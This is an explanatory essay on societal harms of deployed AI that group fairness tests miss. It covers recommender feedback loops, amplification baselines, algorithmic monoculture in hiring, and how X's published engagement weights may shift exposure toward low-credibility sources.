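# Societal harms of deployed AI beyond fairness: feedback loops and the spread of misinformation

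## How a deployed model changes the world it learns from

AI systems in everyday use can cause societal harms, meaning damage to conditions people share, such as reliable public information, trust and a varied culture. Statistical tests of fairness, which compare a system's decisions or errors between groups of people, detect only part of this damage. Much of the damage involves recommender systems, which choose and order the items each user sees, such as posts, videos or products. These systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They train on records of how people responded to earlier feeds, so each version shapes the data the next one learns from.

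In the spring of 2022, for example, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night scrolling by promoting clips in which twenty-eight celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) explains how the platform promoted them. Whenever a user asks for more videos, the platform's software gives each candidate a score, written f(user, video, context), and sends the ten or twenty highest-scoring ones to the phone. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform added a constant b to the scores of the reminder clips until the user had received one. Clips that would otherwise have ranked too low were now shown, and people watched them.

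Those views then became evidence of what the viewers liked. Someone who watches a celebrity clip to the end may well enjoy celebrity videos, but the view happened only because the platform had raised the clip's score. Luo and colleagues argue that such records can lead a system to keep showing related videos after the campaign is over. They also describe the reverse case, in which a user who rarely receives a category of video has little chance to show interest in it, and the lack of views then seems to confirm the low ranking.

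Engagement means recorded user reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Early recommender systems relied heavily on clicks; *Agentic AI* (2026) traces how the large platforms later converged on viewing time, completion, shares and comments. Retraining means fitting a model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. Together, engagement and retraining produce a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or people that determine its later outputs. Engineers have known about this problem since at least 2019, when Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, listed selection bias in user feedback among the problems of ranking videos at Google and chose a model design meant to reduce it.

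### The loop in five steps

1. The model ranks. It predicts how a user will react to each candidate item, turns the predictions into a score and puts the items in order.
2. The user sees the top of the list. On the platform that ran the sleep campaign, a typical feed holds about 400 videos a day, and each batch comes from several million candidates. For that user, everything below the cut might as well not exist.
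3. The user reacts. The same typical user watches about 120 of the 400 for five seconds or longer and passes over the rest more quickly. As *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, only recommended items receive any feedback at all.
4. Publishers adapt. A publisher here is anyone who supplies items, from a newspaper to a teenager with a phone. Many of them study what does well and make more of it. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes producers who aim their videos at the feed's early viewing tests, where the cover and the first three seconds count for more than the substance.
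5. The platform retrains the model on the new reactions, and ranking continues with the updated version.

It takes seconds for a recommender to rank items and for a user to see and react to them. On the global video platform in *Beyond Item IDs* (2026), the ranking itself has to finish within milliseconds. Retraining can also be quick. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *CS3* that the advertising recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou often goes from displaying an item to running an updated model in about 30 minutes, and typically within an hour. The Russian streaming service Yandex Music installs new model weights every ten minutes, and *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 45 minutes between a listener's action and an updated model in use. Full retraining, for instance to introduce a new architecture, happens on a scale of days or weeks, according to *Near-Zero-Overhead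 Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025).

Publishers adapt more slowly than a model updates. A creator can recut a video's opening in an afternoon, but a newsroom that changes what it covers, or a channel that builds an audience for a new format, may need months. A model that updates every ten minutes goes through about 13,000 updates in three months. Users' tastes and habits probably also take months to shift. A week-long study can therefore span about 1,000 updates and still miss most of the adaptation.

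*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) writes the feedback loop in the notation of control engineering. A user has an internal state x, which can stand for tastes or opinions, and receives recommended content y. The user's next state depends on both: x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)). A second function, g(x(t), y(t)), gives the user's visible behavior, such as clicks or purchases. Equations of the same form describe the recommender and the content creators.

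The platform records only what people watch, which makes its data ambiguous. If someone watches more football this month, they may care more about football, or the feed may simply have offered more of it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) treats these as separate loops. An "individual" loop changes the person, while a "feature" loop changes only what the system measures about the person. Both can happen at once. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) notes that recommender systems influence people's preferences and then use the result for later training as if it were ground truth.

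### The kinds of harm at issue

Societal harm is damage to shared conditions, such as public knowledge or trust, that is more than the sum of wrongs to identifiable individuals. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes it from individual harm and from collective harm, which is the sum of individual harms within a group. In targeted political manipulation, for example, a voter may have agreed to a company's use of their data and suffer no loss they could take to court. But if the manipulation changes the result of an election, it affects everyone, including people whose data the company never held.

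Worse public information is the harm that gets the most attention. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not its author intends to deceive. Checking millions of posts is slow, so studies often count material from low-credibility sources, which are publishers that raters have judged to spread falsehoods repeatedly. This method misclassifies some content because low-credibility publishers also run accurate stories, reputable ones make mistakes, and rumours typed directly into posts have no publisher to rate.

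Feeds may also change how people spend their time and what they want. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system has shown them. Political hostility is another concern, but the term "polarisation" must be used carefully because researchers define it in different ways. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) count at least twelve definitions in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. Affective polarisation, the dislike of people who support the opposing party, can rise while everyone's views on taxes and schools stay the same.

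Feedback loops can also reduce variety. *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (Bhadury, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen on short-video platforms. The system recommends popular videos, people watch them, and the training data fills with examples of them. The model memorises those patterns and becomes worse at judging new or niche material. Whether variety has fallen depends on which kind is measured. Pappalardo and colleagues distinguish the range of things one user consumes, the range of people who consume one item, and the variety across a whole platform. A feed that gave everybody the same broad mixture would widen the range each person consumes but erase the differences between what people consume.

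### Amplification and its comparison

Amplification is the extra exposure an algorithm gives an item, relative to a stated baseline. Without a baseline the word has no definite meaning, since any feed that orders posts gives some of them more attention than others. *Lecture II* (2024) makes this point and adds that the right choice of baseline is far from obvious.

Suppose 3,000 people see a post in a ranked feed. In a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, 1,000 people would have seen it. Under the platform's ranking formula from last year, 5,000 would have. It would be correct to report either that the algorithm tripled the post's reach, compared with the chronological feed, or that it reduced that reach by 40%, compared with last year's formula.

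Most experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes one that Twitter ran, in which one group of users received posts in reverse-chronological order and another received the personalised ranking. A chronological feed is a practical baseline but not a neutral one, because it favours accounts that post often or when their followers are awake. It also leaves out strangers' posts, so part of any difference from a ranked feed may come from the wider pool of posts rather than their order. The sleep campaign used a different baseline, the platform's normal ranking without the added constant.

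*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) defines amplification as essentially equal between two groups if, when one person is drawn at random from each, both are equally likely to have the higher amplification. Two groups can meet this definition even if both gain reach, or both lose it, compared with the chronological feed.

### Exposure, belief and harm

Evidence that more people saw a false post does not establish that more people believed it, nor does wider belief establish that the post did more damage. If a post falsely says that a common vaccine causes infertility, platform logs can record how many screens it reached, but not how many people it convinced. Some people scrolled past, some watched in order to mock it, and some already believed the claim. To measure the post's effect on belief, researchers have to ask people who saw it what they think and compare their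 answers with those of similar people who did not.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* randomly assigned about 9,000 participants across four experiments to "slanted" recommendations, which offered more content matching the politics of the last video watched, or to "balanced" ones. It then examined the effects on their political beliefs and behaviour, whereas counting recommended videos would have measured only exposure.

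Showing harm requires separate evidence, such as fewer vaccinations or an outbreak, because many false beliefs never lead to action. Harm can also occur when hardly anyone believes a false post, for instance if a health agency spends weeks rebutting it, or if readers who see many falsehoods begin to doubt accurate reports. Therefore, neither a large exposure figure nor a null result on belief settles whether a post caused harm.

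### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised field experiment, a platform or research team changes something for a random set of real users and compares them with the rest. Because the choice is random, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the change. Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 users from the 10% of the platform's users who were treated and 100,000 from the 90% who were not, and checked that the two samples were similar in the week before the campaign. They still had to infer the retraining step from later feeds and behaviour.

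Such experiments have a serious weakness for studying feedback loops. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that users in the comparison group are never fully isolated, because treated users influence them. If both groups' reactions train the same recommender model, the treatment can also reach the comparison group through that model. And when a change affects only a small share of users, publishers have little reason to alter what they make, so the experiment largely misses their part of the loop. Outsiders also rarely get the access needed to run such an experiment. Observational studies, which analyse existing records without assigning people to groups, can cover far more people but struggle to separate a feed's effects from what its users already wanted.

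An audit systematically tests a system by examining its outputs, its code or both. Outside auditors usually see only outputs. They can recruit real users, whose behaviour is authentic but hard to control, or run "sock puppets", fake accounts that typically follow a script. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used language models to run such accounts. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024, 80 for each of 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, π, but some displayed a different age, gender or location, s. The audit estimates the difference E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π], where Y might be the average share of political posts in the feed. This isolates how the platform responds to, say, a stated age of 55 instead of 25. Such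 an audit can measure exposure but not persuasion, because artificial accounts have no human beliefs to change.

Simulations can run the whole feedback loop, including publishers, for any number of rounds. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a scoring function rates every item for every user, the system recommends the top k, users pick from that list or choose for themselves, and the model retrains on their choices before the next round. Researchers can switch off one step and rerun everything to measure its effect, which no live platform would allow. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, and real users and publishers may behave differently. *CHASE* (2026), which simulates creators who repeatedly rewrite documents to rank higher under a fixed ranking model, states that it makes no causal claims about deployed search systems and no claims about what would happen after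 its twentieth round.

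## Harms that comparisons between groups do not detect

Researchers developed group fairness measures, which are statistical tests of fairness between groups, largely in response to evidence of discrimination. Baumann recounts several of the best-known cases. ProPublica found that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. A widely used healthcare algorithm favoured white patients because it treated past spending as a sign of medical need. In both cases the harm was a difference between groups, so comparing groups could reveal it. Such comparisons can miss harms that fall on everyone equally or that several systems produce together.

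### What the standard measures detect

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Let A be an applicant's group (0 or 1), Ŷ the decision (1 for a loan) and Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay). Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A bank that approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe two flaws in this test. A bank could choose applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, and still pass if the approval rates matched. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, a perfect predictor of repayment fails.

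Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people who have the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The formula requires that people who would repay (y = 1) have the same chance of a loan in either group, and likewise for people who would default (y = 0). Equalised odds therefore detects a model that is accurate for the majority but inaccurate for everyone else. The COMPAS finding was such a violation, because the tool's false alarms were more common for Black defendants.

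Both measures use only the joint statistics of group and decision, plus outcome in the case of equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and prove that no oblivious test can tell apart certain pairs of situations in which the data arose differently, even when people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

### Equal exposure can still double

Suppose a feed has two equally large groups of users, and 3 of every 100 posts shown to each group come from low-credibility sources. After the platform installs a new ranker, the figure rises to 6 in both groups. If Ŷ = 1 means that a displayed post comes from such a source, the demographic parity gap is 0.03 − 0.03 = 0 before the change and 0.06 − 0.06 = 0 after it. If the feed has a million users who each see 100 posts a day, views of posts from these sources rise from 3 million to 6 million a day.

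Equalised odds does not help much here. It requires a correct answer for every decision, and a feed has no obvious one. If Y records whether the user would have clicked, a ranker that identifies the users who would click equally well in both groups satisfies equalised odds at either level of exposure.

The worse result can even score better on a parity test. Suppose another ranker cuts one group's exposure to low-credibility material from 3 posts per 100 to 1 and leaves the other group's at 3. Nobody sees more of this material than before, and the total falls by a third, but the groups now differ by two percentage points, while the ranker that doubled everyone's exposure produces no gap.

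### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers screen the same applicants, and each accepts half of them. If the employers judge independently, the probability that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If they all use the same model and it receives the same CV each time, the probability is 1/2. Among 10,240 applicants, all ten employers reject about 10 people in the first case and 5,120 in the second. Yet in both cases, every employer may accept half of the women and half of the men, and so pass a demographic parity test.

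Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a way to measure its effect on individuals. They divide the share of people who fail with every system by the share expected if failures were independent. If ten employers each reject half of applicants, the ratio is 1 when their decisions are independent and (1/2) ÷ (1/1024) = 512 when they share a model.

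They then tested the measure on US census data, training separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A person counted as a systemic failure if all the models were wrong about them. The ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1, so a study that compared only racial groups would have found almost nothing. Across several datasets, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their overall error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In the image experiments, the systems built without one overlapped most in the people they failed.

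More recently, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real hiring in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records of 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. This is far below the one half in the earlier example, but that example assumed a single model that accepted half of all applicants, and the vendor's algorithms did not fit that description. Buying from different suppliers may not make employers' decisions independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to agree even when they are wrong, which would put ten employers with ten different models somewhere between the two extremes.

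Monoculture can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. They proved that, under two conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better using it whatever its rival does, yet the two would hire better people in total if both used their own evaluators. One condition is that, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first in either is on average better than the one ranked second in the same ranking. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm ranks less accurately.

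The proof compares the total expected quality of two firms' hires when both use the algorithm with the total when both use their own evaluators. U(H) is the expected quality of the first hire if that firm uses its own evaluators. U(A,H) is the expected quality of the second hire if the first firm used the algorithm and the second its own evaluators, and U(H,H) is the expected quality of the second hire if both used their own. At a certain accuracy of the algorithm, a firm whose rival has it is indifferent between adopting it and keeping its own evaluators. Two firms with the algorithm then get U(H) + U(A,H) in total, while two firms with their own evaluators get U(H) + U(H,H). The second total is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, although the total is still lower than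 if both used their own evaluators. The argument does not involve groups of applicants, so no comparison between groups could detect the loss.

Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger to applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that calculations like the one with ten employers implicitly assume more jobs when employers judge independently. If 1,023 of every 1,024 applicants are accepted somewhere, they can all get jobs only if there are nearly as many jobs as applicants. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate goes without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If every ranking is equally likely, a shared algorithm leaves out a given candidate in 2 of 6 possible rankings, and two separate algorithms do so in 12 of 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one third in both cases.

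This is a good objection to the example as an account of unemployment. It is weaker at the screening stage, where passing means that a human recruiter reviews the application. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both Bommasani studies, regards that review as the applicant's chance at the job, while Hedden and Raghavan think it is often worth little to someone who is not hired. The objection also depends on a fixed number of places. A bank that lends to anyone above a cut-off does not have a fixed number of loans to give, so a shared credit model could shut out more people in total.

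Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms can together provide more information about candidates than one equally good algorithm, although a single system that combined them all might do as well or better, if anyone could build it. Other theoretical work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in its model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically if firms respond strategically to the algorithm instead of just following it. The extent of the harm from monoculture is therefore still disputed. Each employer's parity result cannot help settle the dispute, because it is the same with ten independent judges as with one shared model.

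### Four assumptions behind the tests

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that computer scientists miss such harms because they describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings. Fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and labour markets, and they call it an "abstraction error" to attribute it to the software alone. Tests that compare groups usually treat the population as fixed, examine one system at a time, measure individual decisions and count only unequal treatment as harm.

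The assumption of a fixed population fails wherever decisions change the people they concern. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this problem with a model of lending. For group j, the change in the average credit score is

Δμⱼ = Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

Here πⱼ(x) is the share of group j with score x, τⱼ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to a member with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in that borrower's score. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. To equalise its lending rates, a bank makes 1,000 extra loans in the disadvantaged group, and 60% of these borrowers repay. The 600 who repay gain 30,000 points in total, and the 400 who default lose 40,000. Lending rates are now equal, but the extra borrowers' scores have fallen by 10 points on average. The group's average score also falls unless earlier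 borrowers gained enough to offset this.

Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal true positive rates, the y = 1 half of equalised odds, can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline. These results are not a general case against fairness rules, because the rules cause decline in fewer situations if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, which may well happen. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged.

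Testing one system at a time also misses problems other than monoculture. Selbst and colleagues describe risk scores that American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some percentage if courts follow the tool's thresholds. But the vendor has tested only the tool, and the outcome also depends on the judges, who follow its recommendations only some of the time. If they depart from the recommendations more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds.

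Small, widespread effects look negligible when each decision is assessed separately. Smuha gives three reasons why individuals seldom challenge them: people do not know that the harm has occurred, it is too small to be worth a complaint, or they have consented in return for some benefit. All three could apply to the feed whose low-credibility posts doubled. A user who sees six such posts instead of three is unlikely to notice, has lost little and has accepted the platform's terms. The effect on an election or a vaccination campaign comes from millions of these small changes combined.

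Finally, an AI system can harm all groups equally. Smuha describes public officials who rely on AI systems to help decide on welfare benefits or suspected tax fraud. If the officials cannot judge whether the output is justified, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions. This weakens the rule of law for everybody, including people who never apply for a benefit, even if the system makes the same errors in every group.

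### Where misinformation falls among the harms

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms described in them into five kinds. The last column of the table below gives a judgement of how well comparisons between groups can detect each kind.

| Kind of harm | What it covers | Example | What a comparison between groups can detect |
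|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs that reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women | Differences in how often and how a system depicts each group |
| Allocative | Withheld opportunities or resources | A recruitment tool ranks men's CVs higher | Unequal acceptance or error rates |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some users | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers | Unequal error rates |
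| Interpersonal | Damage to relationships, privacy, health or personal control | A man tracks a former partner through a car's app | Whether one group suffers more, but not how common the abuse is |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | A recommender spreads misinformation | Who receives more of it, but not the total |

Shelby and colleagues class misinformation as an information harm, which is a subdivision of societal harm. Information harms also include disinformation, which is deliberately false, and "malinformation", which is genuine information shared to cause harm. Beyond individual posts, the category covers cases where dominant views, repeated by language models for instance, crowd out other ways of knowing. The same misinformation can harm both society and a particular group. If false polling dates circulate mainly among one ethnic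 minority, they damage the election and also lead some of its members to miss the vote.

Researchers describe societal harms more often than they measure them. Shelby and colleagues began with 68 themes that they classed as societal, against 11 for allocative harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) covers 791 measures of ethical AI from 257 computing papers. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, and 87.5% of the fairness measures assessed only a model, its output, or both. Few measures of any kind dealt with interactions across a whole system. The main search ended in August 2023 and looked for papers about ethical principles, so it probably missed many studies of misinformation that do not use that vocabulary. The paper is good evidence about what the responsible-AI literature measures, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

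### How much of the criticism survives

Fairness researchers have also studied change over time and society at large. Selbst and his co-authors wrote as members of the field, and Liu and colleagues, who published their lending model in 2018, cite work from 2017 on feedback in predictive policing. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification method that accounts for delayed effects. It keeps the probability of returning a solution with unfair long-term effects below a tolerance set by the user. By 2024 there was enough of this work for a survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), which treats fairness as something to maintain continuously as the population changes. Baumann's thesis classifies feedback loops, although it still sets out to quantify machine learning's impact on society "in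 terms of the unfairness caused".

Comparisons between groups are still useful when a harm is societal. If average exposure to low-credibility sources rises from 3 posts per 100 to 6, it may have doubled for everyone, or it may have tripled for half of the users and stayed the same for the rest. Only a breakdown by group can distinguish these cases, which may need different remedies. In the hiring records, besides the applicants who failed everywhere, Bommasani and colleagues found that 25.87% of applications from Black candidates went to positions whose screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US employment standards. For Asian candidates the figure was 14.74%. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), the two problems are connected, because when language models share biases, some groups face rejection by every employer more often than others.

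A system that passes a group fairness test may still be doing serious societal harm that the test does not detect. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, similarly argues that EU rules overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Fairness research already offers part of the remedy. Liu and colleagues calculate Δμ separately for each group, so their measure would show a decline even if both groups declined equally. An audit of a feed could also report each group's exposure before and after a change, along with the gap between the groups.

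Anyone running such an audit would still need to decide how much exposure is too much. Parity has a natural target, a gap of zero, which may be one reason it is popular. The number of low-credibility posts per hundred has no equally obvious target, and Rismani and colleagues found that many existing measures come with little guidance on where to set a threshold.

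## How a feed turns predicted reactions into exposure

How much low-credibility material a feed shows depends largely on how its software scores posts. Most platforms keep their scoring formulas confidential, but X (called Twitter until July 2023) released code for its main feed, "For You", in March 2023 and again in 2026. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* notes that the 2023 release lacked key parameters and the underlying data, but it was enough to follow a post from publication to someone's screen.

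### From 1,500 candidates to one score

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 system from this code. When a user opened the feed, X first collected about 1,500 candidate posts. About half came from accounts the user followed. Other programs found the rest among posts from accounts the user didn't follow, using communities of similar users and connections between accounts. A simple statistical model called the Light Ranker then discarded the weaker candidates.

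The remaining posts went to the Heavy Ranker, a neural network with several thousand inputs describing the user, the author, the post and earlier engagement. For each post, it estimated the probability that this particular user would reply, repost, like, open the author's profile, watch the video or give negative feedback. The last step combined the estimates into one score:

S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight X gave that reaction. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The feed ordered posts by S. Ordering items by the reactions a model predicts they will draw is called engagement-based ranking.

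The probabilities are forecasts that more data can improve, while the company decides the weights, which set how much each reaction counts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change such weights often, and that X had already updated its published file once. That may be why NYU CSMaP's early analysis valued a reply at 27 reposts, exactly twice the later figure.

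Suppose the Heavy Ranker makes predictions about one user and two posts. Post A is a long explanation of a city's budget, with a probability of 0.02 for a reply, 0.03 for a repost and 0.10 for a like. Post B is a slogan over a photograph, with probabilities of 0.005, 0.10 and 0.40. If no other reactions matter, the 2023 weights give:

A: 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35

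B: 13.5 × 0.005 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.0675 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.3675

B ranks higher, although the user is only a quarter as likely to reply to it. Its higher chances of a repost and a like add 0.22 to its score, while its lower chance of a reply subtracts 0.2025.

### How the weights have changed

X released a new version of the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the accompanying notes, X describes a new prediction model based on xAI's Grok model. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The final score was still a weighted combination of predictions.

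The weights themselves followed on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, lists the main values:

| Predicted reaction | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
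| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5, while the repost and like weights had stayed the same. With these weights, post A scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.18 and post B scores 0.025 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.325. B's lead over A grows from 5% to about 80%.

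The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. Some X users misread the list and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), and X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, but the negative weights can still decide a post's position. If the model predicted a 1 in 1,000 chance that this user would report post B, B's score would drop by 0.234 to 0.091, below A's.

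After computing the sum, the software adjusts it in several ways. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, explains that the software multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and that of a third by 0.4375. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and it can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. If B comes from a stranger, its score falls from 0.325 to about 0.244, which is still higher than A's.

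Whether two users follow each other makes a bigger difference. In July 2026 X began to favour posts from these mutual followers, as Hutchinson reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026). JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by mutual followers, raising it from 5 to 20. If post A comes from a mutual follower, its score rises from 0.18 to 0.48 and it overtakes B.

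X has continued to change the weights. By early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had changed four times since August to reach −55.72. These figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so they are less certain than the August values. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes the effect on feeds as uncertain. Any list of weights may therefore be out of date within weeks. X has added up weighted predictions since 2023, however, and Li and Gao argue that this practice is what helps misinformation spread.

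### Quick reactions as substitutes for replies

In a sum, more of one reaction can make up for less of another. Under the 2023 weights, raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points has the same effect as raising the chance of a reply by one point. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They prove that reactions substitute for each other at fixed rates if and only if the scoring rule ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum with positive weights. X can therefore change these rates by adjusting its weights, but as long as likes and reposts have positive weights, enough of them can replace replies.

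Li and Gao divide reactions into quick and considered ones, following a psychological theory that separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Users can like or repost with one click, often without reading the post. Replying or quoting, which means reposting with a comment, involves reading and writing. Li and Gao argue that posts from low-credibility sources draw more of their engagement from quick reactions. If so, a formula that accepts quick reactions in place of considered ones gives these posts more exposure than one that requires considered reactions.

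Li and Gao measured the difference in reactions on real posts, comparing 3,116 that linked to low-credibility sources with 6,853 that linked to mainstream news outlets and had drawn the same total engagement. On average, replies made up 33.0% of a low-credibility post's replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% for a mainstream post. The absolute differences were small. Low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while mainstream posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts.

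To find out how a different formula would treat the same posts, Li and Gao built a simulation. They started with 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, and trained a small version of the Heavy Ranker on some of them to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. A simple rule turned each score into exposure:

E = β × S / median(S)

Li and Gao set β to about 101 so that the simulated posts drew about as many replies as real ones. With this value, a post with the median score gets 101 views and a post with twice that score gets 202. The number of views and the predicted probabilities then determined how many reactions each post received, with some random variation. About 2% of the 40 million posts had a credibility label, and the main test used 5,000 of those, half from each kind of source. They simulated each formula 100 times.

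Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of weights. Compared with the 2023 weights, 74.3% shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources, while X's August 2026 weights made no statistically detectable difference. Their conclusion that changing the weights does not help is slightly too strong, because one combination achieved 64% of the effect of their own proposal while keeping posts fairly close to their original order (a rank correlation of at least 0.90). But only 1% of the combinations achieved at least half of the proposal's effect, and the obvious remedy of counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9%.

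### A threshold for predicted replies

The formula that Li and Gao recommend multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1:

S × σ((S_slow − θ) / c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c determines how abruptly the penalty sets in. A post keeps half its score when S_slow equals θ, and less when S_slow is below θ.

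In the main test, θ was 1 and c was 0.5. If neither example post is likely to draw quotes, post A has an S_slow of 0.27 and a multiplier of about 0.188, so its score falls from 0.35 to 0.066. Post B has an S_slow of 0.0675 and a multiplier of about 0.134, so its score falls from 0.3675 to 0.049. Both posts lose most of their score, but A now ranks above B.

With total exposure held constant, this formula reduced low-credibility sources' share of exposure by 5.0% when θ was 1 and by 8.1% when θ was 2. These reductions are relative, so a share of 20% would fall to 19.0% or 18.4%. The top tenth of posts stayed the same. Li and Gao found no loss of engagement, but that result relies on the simulated ranker's predictions because no real users saw the reordered feed.

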